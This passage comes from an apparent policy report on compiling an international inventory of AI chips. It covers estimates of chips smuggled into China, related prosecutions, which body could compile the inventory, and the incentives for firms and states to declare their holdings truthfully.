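For now, TPUs are the larger source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's range for them spans 1.4 million H100e, while ChinaTalk's range for all Chinese-designed chips spans 540,000 H100e. But Google could remove most of the uncertainty about TPUs by opening its purchase records, which inspectors could check against Broadcom's and TSMC's. The Chinese total depends on records from SMIC, Huawei and about ten smaller designers, and no foreign company has records that inspectors could use to check the figures for chips made entirely in China.

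## Estimating how many chips were smuggled or rerouted

TSMC and Nvidia recorded some of the AI chips now in China as ordinary products, but a false buyer or destination then hid where they went. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

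### Which entry goes wrong

A diverted chip stays in the production total, because a factory made it and Nvidia sold it. The errors come later, in the records of who has it and where:

| How the chip leaves the recorded trade | What the records show | False or missing entry |
|---|---|---|
| A front company buys it for someone else | The front company as final user | Owner |
| Resellers pass it on without reporting the sale | An earlier owner | Owner, often location too |
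| It travels to China through a third country | The third country as destination | Location |
| A shipper describes it as another product | No AI chip at all | Model |
| Someone shows inspectors a fake in its place | A chip that has already gone | Location, condition, serial number |

Prosecutors in Singapore have charged officers of the Aperia group of companies with fraud. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), the officers falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that a company in the group would be the final user of the servers it bought. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

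The effect on an inventory depends on what the front company declares. If it has closed or declares nothing, the chips count as unaccounted for, and inspectors at least know they are missing. If it declares every chip it bought, its declaration matches the sales records and the inventory looks complete. Only a check on the chips themselves would then reveal that the company doesn't have them. If the real holder in China also declared the chips, they would appear twice, but a holder of smuggled chips has little reason to declare them without some legal protection.

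Epoch AI's estimate excludes chips that stay abroad while Chinese customers rent them over a network. The recorded owner and location of these chips may be accurate.

### From allegations to an estimate

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled or rerouted chips in two ways. One estimate starts with chips that leave the legitimate supply chain outside China, and the other starts with chips on sale inside China.

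For the estimate of diversion, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 12 cases. The entries here are rounded, so they don't add up exactly:

| Alleged source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

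Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost 90 per cent of the H100e, so Epoch AI discounts both. It assumes that smugglers diverted between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a middle value of 80 per cent.

The last step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected, and this matters far more than the discounts. Suppose investigators had confirmed 200,000 H100e of smuggled chips:

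| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2 million H100e |
| 25 per cent | 800,000 H100e |
| 80 per cent | 250,000 H100e |

These figures are an illustration and not Epoch AI's calculation, but its model works in much the same way. If the Supermicro and Megaspeed figures are set at the middle of their assumed ranges, about 190,000 H100e of allegations remain, and the 80 per cent accuracy rate cuts that to about 150,000. Dividing by Epoch AI's middle detection rate of 25 per cent gives 600,000. Dividing by 10 and 80 per cent gives 1.5 million and about 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection can account for nearly all of the width. (A footnote in the study gives the top of the detection range as 60 per cent, not 80, which would raise the low end of the rough calculation to 250,000.)

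No direct evidence supports the 25 per cent figure. Epoch AI bases it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Epoch AI thinks chip smuggling should be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments.

The comparison with tax may be too generous for 2024, when there was little enforcement. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calculates that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget. But investigators have been much busier since Epoch AI published in April 2026, and they may now know about a larger share of the smuggling in 2024 and 2025.

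### Counting dealers inside China

Reporters can find dealers of restricted American chips in China because selling the chips is not illegal there and dealers have to reach customers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them, including one vendor who described a single order of 2,000 chips.

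Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, with sales of 204 to 12,000 chips a year each. In proportional terms, 75 dealers selling 1,560 chips each is near the middle of both ranges:

75 × 1,560 = 117,000 chips

Some buyers arrange their own imports instead of using a dealer. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through dealers, which raises the estimate in the example to about 143,000 chips. For 2025, Epoch AI also allows for a few much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States had restricted the H20. The Financial Times reported that one seller sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

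This method gives an estimate of about 700,000 H100e over both years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide because the method multiplies the number of dealers by the amount each one sells, and both numbers are uncertain, so if each is twice as high as estimated, the total is four times as high.

### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging simulated results from each, with more weight on diversion. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to 700,000 than to the diversion estimate of 530,000 despite that weighting. Both sets of results include a few very high values, and averaging them pulls the median up.

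Averaging also narrows the range. The combined low end of 290,000 is higher than the low end of either estimate. That would be reasonable if their errors were independent, but the two estimates share some evidence. For example, the Financial Times found Supermicro servers on sale in China, and nobody knows how many of them came from the scheme in the Supermicro indictment. An inventory team that wants a cautious lower figure should probably use the 180,000 from the diversion estimate.

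Epoch AI says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. That claim is slightly stronger than its model supports, since the model gives a 5 per cent chance of a total below 290,000.

### Why CNAS and ChinaTalk get lower figures

CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024 and ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025. Epoch AI converted their results so that it could compare them with its own:

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
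|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years, H100e | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk's total for both years is higher than the sum of the two H100e figures above it because ChinaTalk counted each of the roughly 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate as one H100e. Epoch AI calculates that about a third of those chips were older A100s, which would reduce ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

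The 2025 estimates differ in both the number of chips and the mix of models. Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells, so its average chip equals about 1.7 H100e, compared with 1.4 for ChinaTalk. With ChinaTalk's average, Epoch AI's 280,000 chips would equal about 404,000 H100e. The mix therefore accounts for about 76,000 of the 168,000 H100e gap between the two estimates, and the number of chips accounts for the rest.

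The CNAS estimate for 2024 ranges from 17,000 to 772,000 chips. Its model covers small shipments through shell companies and large purchases by cloud companies that act as fronts. As a separate check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warns that this data is patchy and probably unreliable, and several dealers could easily have advertised the same chips.

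The rough agreement between the three estimates is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's number and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's ranges for dealers and their sales. A single piece of news can also change an estimate substantially. When prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

### Megaspeed's imports and its data centres

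Another way to look for diverted chips is to compare two records that ought to agree. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. At Megaspeed's sites, Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000:

136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000 unmatched

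Epoch AI thinks most of the unmatched chips were Blackwells, which is why it counts them as 111,000 H100e. The gap does not establish that any of them went to China, and there are several innocent ways it could have arisen:

- Megaspeed may have imported some of the chips after Nvidia's visits.
- Some may have been in warehouses, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit.
- Megaspeed may have lawfully sold some or returned them to a supplier.
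- The two counts may define a chip differently.

The last possibility could change the count substantially. Nvidia has sometimes counted each of a Blackwell's two dies as a separate processor. If 100,000 of the 136,000 imports were dies, they would make only 50,000 chips, and the total would be 86,000 chips. There is no public evidence that this happened. Serial numbers, delivery dates and a warehouse list would quickly settle most of these questions.

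Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Tan (2026), in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, reports that Malaysia's trade ministry describes Megaspeed's local affiliate as importing servers for its own use in rented data centres. But the ministry has not cleared the company and is working with customs to find out whether any chips were re-exported.

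The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026 and alleges that the company diverted chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Singapore is also still investigating the company, although its police concluded in February 2026 that they had insufficient evidence of an offence by Megaspeed's former chief executive.

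Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed then imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). At about $34,000 per chip, the average price of its earlier imports, that would be about 23,000 chips. Other Nvidia customers must have supplied them, so Nvidia's direct sales records would not show them under Megaspeed's name.

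### Comparing import and export statistics

Every legal export should appear in the official statistics of both the country it leaves and the country it enters. Statisticians call the comparison "mirror data". In an invented example, Chinese customs recorded $4 billion of server imports from Malaysia over two years, but Malaysian customs recorded only $1 billion of server exports to China, leaving $3 billion unmatched.

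If all of it were AI servers with the same mix and prices as in Epoch AI's Supermicro estimate, it would be about 96,000 chips, or 169,000 H100e. Chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price on the Chinese grey market. If importers declared those prices, the same money would buy only 48,000 to 64,000 chips.

However, importing countries generally record goods by where they were made, while exporting countries record them by where they are going. A server that a factory in Malaysia sends to China through Singapore can therefore count as an import from Malaysia in Chinese data and as an export to Singapore in Malaysian data. Malaysia has a large electronics industry, so this could explain much of a gap between the two countries' figures. Malaysian export figures may also leave out goods that pass through a free-trade zone, and the two customs agencies may put the same machine under different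 codes.

Other differences would matter little. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but even a 10 per cent addition would raise Malaysia's $1 billion to only $1.1 billion. Goods that left in one year and arrived in the next could shift the totals slightly.

The gap would not be an upper limit on smuggling through Malaysia either, since servers that smugglers describe as something else would not appear as servers in either set of trade records. It would be most useful as a lead for investigators, who could ask both agencies for the individual shipments that make up the totals and include the figures for Singapore and Hong Kong. They should not add the result to Megaspeed's 50,000 chips, because Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia and the same servers could explain both gaps.

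### The US prosecutions to December 2026

By mid-November 2026, federal prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The alleged quantities are worth billions of dollars, but defendants have admitted to much less.

The largest case concerns Supermicro's servers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, but not Supermicro itself.

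| Case | What prosecutors allege | What defendants have admitted | Still open in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion bought through a front, much of it sent to China | The broker pleaded guilty to four counts | The co-founder pleaded not guilty; the manager is at large |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | A network sent advanced chips to China and other restricted places | A company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling | Charges against two other businessmen |
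| Thailand route | Three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips for China | No reported plea | Charges against all three |

The broker's guilty plea turns part of the Supermicro case from an allegation into an admission. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States among the counts. But the plea convicts only the broker; the co-founder is due in court in May 2027, and no court has decided how many servers reached China.

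The Houston case offers much firmer numbers, though small ones. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, prosecutors announced the seizure of more than $50 million of chips, which officials can count. Epoch AI uses the company's plea deal as its source for 1,776 H100s that reached China. This is the only quantity in the study's list attributed to a plea, and it makes up 0.6 per cent of the 282,000 H100e.

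A count of smuggled chips should exclude the Thailand case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged attempt to obtain chips from a Californian hardware company. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said that the defendants never received any from it.

Newer charges could raise the total of known cases. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company owner, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges over 917 servers. These may be the same case, since 917 servers at about $330,000 each would cost about $300 million. Anyone updating Epoch AI's list should check this before adding both.

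The five federal cases that EconoTimes reviewed involve 14 defendants and include some guilty pleas and judgments, as well as one ruling that excluded key evidence. An inventory should therefore record the legal status of the case behind each quantity and update it as courts decide.

### What the dummy servers mean for inspections

Prosecutors allege that the front company in the Supermicro case used its dummy servers at more than one inspection. Supermicro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, and some of the same dummies reappeared when the Commerce Department inspected that December. At eight chips each, 2,107 real servers would have held almost 17,000 chips.

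If the allegation is true, the August count made the records worse, because false owner and location entries now appeared to have passed an audit. A second visit by a different organisation might not have helped, since the company could have relabelled the same dummies for any visitor.

### How far an investigation can repair the records

A successful case can correct many old entries at once. The Supermicro indictment covers two years of purchases, and each sale had paperwork naming a final user that seemed plausible until investigators looked into it. Once an inventory team knows that a buyer was a front, it can check every invoice in the buyer's name and mark the owner and location as false. Serial numbers from those invoices would identify the chips if they later turned up in a Chinese data centre.

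Investigators can also obtain records that outsiders never see. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The broker in the Supermicro case must provide information and testimony if prosecutors want it. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents, according to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* published by Hendrix (2026).

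But prosecutors need only enough evidence to prove a crime, which may be much less than a full list of chips. In the $2.5 billion Supermicro case, they have specified only about a fifth of that amount as having reached China. Prosecutors in Taiwan were more precise in another case, alleging in an indictment that 74 of 130 servers went to China. Even that doesn't show who has the servers now, and American investigators have few ways to find out. Chinese dealers may have kept ordinary invoices, since their sales were legal in China, and these could become very useful if China joined an agreement.

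Investigations are also slow. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and the public still doesn't know how many chips the company diverted, if any. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed smuggling was taking place. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) notes that Huang gave no figure for Megaspeed. It argues that investigators will have to work with Nvidia and all of its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centres.

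If prosecutors proved every allegation on Epoch AI's list and inspectors found every chip, they would account for 282,000 H100e. That would still leave about 380,000 missing under Epoch AI's central estimate, or about 1.3 million at the top of its range.

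## Choosing who compiles the inventory

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so the US government could compile most of a world inventory by asking them what they have. Counting the rest is harder, and convincing rival governments that the inventory is accurate may be even harder.

A good compiler would have access to the relevant records, legal power to demand missing ones, the ability to keep the inventory secret, and credibility with rivals. No candidate has all four. BIS has good records but little credibility in China, while a neutral non-profit might be more credible but couldn't make anyone report.

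### What BIS can already see

BIS has licence applications and export filings that list quantities and end users. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that these show cumulative past shipments, not what is at a site now. If a data centre imported 10,000 chips and later resold 4,000, the filings would still add up to 10,000.

BIS's general record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs either. But data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep such logs and report twice a year, so the United States has begun a small part of a count. Governments may have gone further in private, since an intelligence agency would have little reason to announce a count.

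BIS is also short of money. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully close the gap. They favour having private companies do much of the checking. Accredited auditors could help, but no accreditation system exists yet.

### Proposals for an American register

Most sales to American data centres need no export licence, so BIS has little information about the largest part of the world's stock. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI partly addressed this by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, to require reports on the location and total power of clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. Clusters smaller than about 50,000 H100s, measured at their 8-bit speed, were exempt. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on AI risk, asked BIS for a registry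 of any large group of advanced chips in the United States. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A new order could revive the idea. Convergence Analysis, the research group that evaluated a chip registration policy, thinks a president could direct BIS to create a register immediately but would need Congress to fund it. It expected registration to work if two or three vendors took part, because Nvidia and AMD sold nearly all AI chips at the time. Google and Amazon would now have to take part as well.

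Tracking chips abroad would be more contentious. The United States would have to expand its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some foreign goods made with American technology. Two foreign companies might then have to tell the US government about a sale between them, and Convergence Analysis expects allies to object.

Congress has been considering a more direct legal basis. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each controlled chip's location and current end user, and make licence holders supply the information. That would still miss chips sold without a licence. The House bill would help with these because, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2026), it would also require companies that need no licence, but produce, sell or transfer advanced AI chips or take part in doing so, to give the department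 information on request. The office expects these companies to have the information readily available.

For a baseline, this is the most useful clause in either bill. It would apply to Nvidia, the server makers and the resellers, and arguably to the buyers too, since they take part in the sale. A House committee approved the legislation in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In June a congressman offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman backed including a group of chip bills in the same package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). How useful any final law is for an inventory will depend on whether it keeps the clauses on records and information.

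*BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) describes a narrower proposal, which would require companies to tell BIS when more than 100 controlled computers change owner or location and a foreign party or place is involved. At eight chips per server, a sale of 800 chips could go unreported. Companies would also report only changes, so the notices could update a baseline but not create one.

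Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* opposes tracking altogether, arguing that it would make foreign buyers doubt American chips and that Congress should give BIS more money and staff instead. The objection is stronger against location-tracking features in the chips than against an inventory, which can use existing invoices and serial numbers. Extra staff at BIS would help with either approach.

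### Taiwan, the EU and China

Taiwan's government could ask for the best production records, because TSMC and several large server makers are based there. However, Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and would probably reject an official Taiwanese count. TSMC could partly avoid this problem by giving its figures to a private auditor.

The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report on their energy use. 500 kilowatts is enough for about 340 H100s, based on Epoch AI's power estimates. The EU could add questions about chip models and quantities if it changed the law, but the resulting inventory would cover only chips in Europe.

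Only the Chinese government can compel SMIC, Huawei and the smaller Chinese designers to open their records. It may also be best placed to count smuggled chips, because firms could report them without admitting to a crime under Chinese law. The firms might still fear American penalties if the US government obtained the list. A world inventory needs China's count, but outsiders would find it the hardest to check.

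### Compilers with no power to compel

Vendors and foundries have the best records of production and first sales. Without a new law, they could publish how many chips of each model they have made, or let an auditor combine their files. But they shouldn't compile the inventory themselves. Nvidia has an interest in how many chips appear to have gone to China, Google would be counting its own TPUs, and competitors could break competition law by sharing customer lists.

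Epoch AI and similar groups need no permission to publish estimates, which anyone can then examine. But they have to guess at what companies won't disclose, and the guesses can be badly wrong, as with Amazon's Trainium2 chips. These groups are more useful for checking official totals than for compiling them.

Intelligence agencies may find sites that nobody declares, as they did with most of the secret nuclear facilities in Baker's review. But they usually can't show their evidence, and no rival would accept an inventory on their word. Their findings are more useful for deciding where inspectors should look.

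The essay in Asterisk describes a government agency as the most plausible keeper of a chip registry, but also suggests an industry association or an independent watchdog. A non-profit could start with companies that volunteer, but its inventory would miss anyone with something to hide, and a court in its home country could order it to hand over its files. It would be safer if it only stored encrypted declarations that it couldn't read.

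A new international body would be the most credible compiler, provided both the United States and China joined. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, states find and list their own chips while a treaty body coordinates the work and checks documents and sites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that such a body could operate like the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement, two groups of governments that coordinate export controls. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and neither group inspects its members.

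*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building up to a "Secure Chips Agreement" in phases, starting with a registry and moving on to random audits. Members would restrict non-members' access to the best chips. If China stayed out, it would probably see the registry as another export control. Before any treaty, an international body could do little more than write a common form and collect voluntary reports.

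### Parallel inventories, exchanged later

The United States and China could each compile an inventory of the AI compute in their own territory, using the same form, cut-off date and conversion table, and exchange the inventories only when an agreement requires it. Each government would use its own legal powers, and neither would have to admit a foreign compiler. START's first data exchange worked much the same way, with each side describing its own weapons.

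Having someone other than BIS compile the inventory is the best answer to Chinese distrust. BIS decides which American chips China may buy, so Chinese companies would reasonably expect it to use their data in the next round of controls. In July 2026 Beijing denounced a move to add three export-control measures to the American defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China is unlikely to accept a BIS count of its chips, whatever confidentiality BIS promises.

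However, separate inventories would leave gaps. Chinese companies rent many chips in data centres abroad. If only the United States and China took part, and each listed only the chips on its own soil, chips in Malaysia would appear in neither inventory. Each government should therefore separately list the chips that its companies own or rent abroad.

The two sides could then disclose their inventories in stages. Here is how this might work for an invented country with 900,000 chips at 300 sites:

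| Stage | What the other side receives | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing | A short code computed from the full list | Detect any later change to the list |
| Totals | 500,000 H100s and 400,000 B200s | Compare them with vendors' sales |
| Size bands | 20 sites above 10,000 chips, 280 smaller | Compare them with power data and satellite images |
| Site list | Addresses and quantities, for inspectors only | Choose sites to visit |
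| Serial numbers | Numbers for the chosen sites | Match chips to invoices |

A government has to seal its site list before it announces its total. Otherwise it could announce the total now and write the list years later, leaving out any sites it had since decided to hide. The sealed list could still be false, and the government could refuse to open it, but the other side would at least know that it had refused.

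The totals are useful even if the process stops there, because the other side could ask about any shortfall relative to vendors' records without learning any addresses.

### Keeping the list confidential

Companies would object that their chip counts are commercial secrets, because competitors could use them to work out how much computing power a firm can sell or use for training. But governments already handle similar data. Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can see American export filings, which the government keeps from the public for commercial and security reasons.

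Published totals can also reveal confidential figures. If two companies own all the AI chips in a country and its government announces a total of 500,000, the one with 300,000 can work out that its rival has 200,000. When so few firms are involved, governments should publish combined totals for several countries or chip models and give the detailed figures only to inspectors.

The site list is more dangerous because an enemy could use it to choose targets and thieves could use it to find warehouses where chips are stored. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, 1,000 B200s in storage would be worth $33 million to $42 million.

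Secrecy offers the largest data centres limited protection because satellites can already see them. The IAEA publishes the locations of nuclear power reactors, which are also potential targets. These points don't apply to warehouses and small sites, or to a full ranking of sites by importance. The safest course is to keep the site list in the country that compiled it until inspections begin, then show inspectors only the parts they need.

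Scher and colleagues also propose that states move their chips into fewer, monitored facilities, which an inventory doesn't require. Consolidating the chips would make inspection easier but would also make each facility a more valuable target.

### Whether the US–China dialogue offers a venue

In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. By November the plans also included sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of these descriptions mentions counting chips.

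The American trade representative said that the September talks that prepared the announcement excluded controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue. Discussing how many chips China has would be difficult without discussing how many it is allowed to buy. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the dialogue's relationship to chip controls among the issues still to settle.

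The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention an inventory, but the two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel is even less suitable, since it is meant for sending alerts. In late September it was still a concept, and the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious incident, according to Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026).

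The two sides could still use the dialogue for the small task of agreeing on a blank declaration form, which would not require either to disclose figures or change its export policy. Bessent has called for more transparency between the two countries on AI, and China could propose the form itself. That might appeal to Beijing because the United States has shaped much of the agenda so far, according to Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research centre.

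### Which compiler suits which situation

| Compiler | Access to records | Power to demand them | Protection of secrets | Credibility with rivals | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Good for exports, poor for domestic sales | Strong over licence holders | Good | Low in China | The United States wants to count its own chips soon |
| Taiwan | Excellent for production | Strong over TSMC and local server makers | Good | Beijing would probably reject it | Inspectors need a check on vendors |
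| EU | Limited so far | Strong in Europe after a change in the law | Good | Moderate | Europe joins a wider count |
| China | The only access to SMIC's records | Strong at home | Good | Low in Washington without checks | An exchange of inventories is likely |
| Vendors and foundries | Excellent up to the first sale | None beyond contracts | Good | Low if they check themselves | No law exists yet and an auditor can combine their files |
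| Independent researchers | Mostly public sources | None | Little to protect | Moderate | Others need an open estimate to compare with |
| Intelligence agencies | Some hidden sites | Secret collection | Very good | Low | Inspectors need leads on undeclared chips |
| Non-profit register | Whatever members volunteer | None | Depends on its home country's courts | Potentially good | Both sides want a neutral custodian |
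| New international body | Whatever members agree to give | Strong only after a treaty | Untested | Highest if both sides join | A treaty is in force or close |

As of December 2026, no treaty is close and no exchange is scheduled. The most practical choice is for BIS to count chips in the United States, using a form that China could also use. The five largest owners could start by volunteering their figures, but BIS would probably need a provision like the House bill's information clause to get figures from the rest.

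## Getting firms and states to declare truthfully

A law can make companies file declarations, but some will gain by filing false ones. Governments face similar temptations, and their false declarations can go uncorrected for much longer. A 1990 dispute over Soviet tank numbers took seven months to settle. Syria left chemical weapons out of its 2013 declaration and declared them more than 12 years later, only after its government fell.

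### Reasons to misstate a holding

A holder might leave chips out of its declaration to keep a reserve outside any later limit, to hide smuggled chips or to avoid sanctions. For example, a Chinese cloud company that lists thousands of restricted H100s gives the US government a reason to blacklist it.

Even a state that intends to obey an agreement may leave chips out of its declaration. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which governments believe that the openness needed to show compliance would make them less safe. A defence ministry might omit its own data centres for this reason alone.

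States and firms can gain by overstating their holdings if later limits are a percentage of the baseline. If a state with 100,000 chips declares 120,000 and then agrees to halve its stock, it can keep 60,000 instead of 50,000. Governments and firms could also overstate their holdings to look like leaders in AI. But invented chips are usually easier to expose than hidden ones, and negotiators could remove much of the incentive by basing quotas only on chips that inspectors have seen.

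Others may delay their declarations, which gives them time to move chips abroad, sell them to an affiliate or lose the invoices. Requiring them to declare what they held on a date that has already passed, as in START, makes delay less useful.

### Lying to a government and lying between governments

A firm that lies to its own government risks searches, fines and prosecution, and any employee who knows about the hidden chips could report them. No court has similar powers over a government that lies to another government. The other government can impose sanctions or leave the agreement, but it can't search a data centre in Beijing or Virginia without permission. The lying government can also order its firms to keep false records that match its declaration.

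An honest government can still submit a false declaration if its firms deceive it or it doesn't control everything on its territory. Syria's new government has cooperated closely with inspectors, but 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that inspectors already knew about. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the Syrian army opened an investigation.

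A rival would find it hard to tell whether a government had cheated or had been deceived by its own firms. If a Chinese firm hid 5,000 chips from Beijing, Washington might reasonably suspect that Beijing knew. An agreement should therefore give governments a fixed period to correct their declarations without penalty, and the parties should judge each other partly on how they treat firms that lied.

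### When concealment pays

As a rough test, a holder gains by hiding chips when:

benefit of hiding > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a limit is in force and a firm could hide 10,000 chips, which would be worth $300 million to it as a secret reserve. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent and the penalty is $1 billion, the expected penalty is $200 million, so the firm gains by hiding the chips. If only one of these figures changes, declaring the chips becomes the better choice when the penalty exceeds $1.5 billion or the chance of detection exceeds 30 per cent.

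Now suppose the firm has to declare before any limit exists, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that one will follow. The reserve is then worth only $30 million to it. But the penalty is probably smaller too, because there is no treaty to break:

| | Limit in force | No limit, weak law | No limit, stronger law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of hiding | $300 million | $30 million | $30 million |
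| Chance of detection | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Penalty | $1 billion | $50 million | $200 million |
| Expected penalty | $200 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| Better choice for the firm | Hide | Hide | Declare |

Early declarations are therefore not automatically honest, but a much smaller penalty is enough to deter lying. In this example, the penalty must exceed $150 million, compared with $1.5 billion once the limit is in force. The required penalty rises as a treaty gets closer. If the firm thought a limit had a 50 per cent chance, the reserve would be worth $150 million and the penalty would have to exceed $750 million.

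A government could also announce that any later agreement will punish lies in the early declaration. With a 10 per cent chance of an agreement, a 20 per cent chance of detection and a $1 billion penalty, this adds $20 million to the expected cost of lying. Together with the weak law's $10 million, this just cancels the benefit of lying. The threat works only if firms believe that a future government will carry it out.

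The test is less reliable for states, since nobody can convincingly estimate what a secret military reserve is worth. But starting while the stakes are low may also help with states. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range ones.

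### An honest entry can be a confession

Smuggled chips are the hardest case, because a truthful declaration can bring a penalty. A front company in Singapore or Malaysia that lists its real holdings may be confessing to fraud. A buyer in China may have broken no Chinese law, but the serial numbers it declares could lead American investigators to its supplier. The buyer could then lose its source of chips and be blacklisted.

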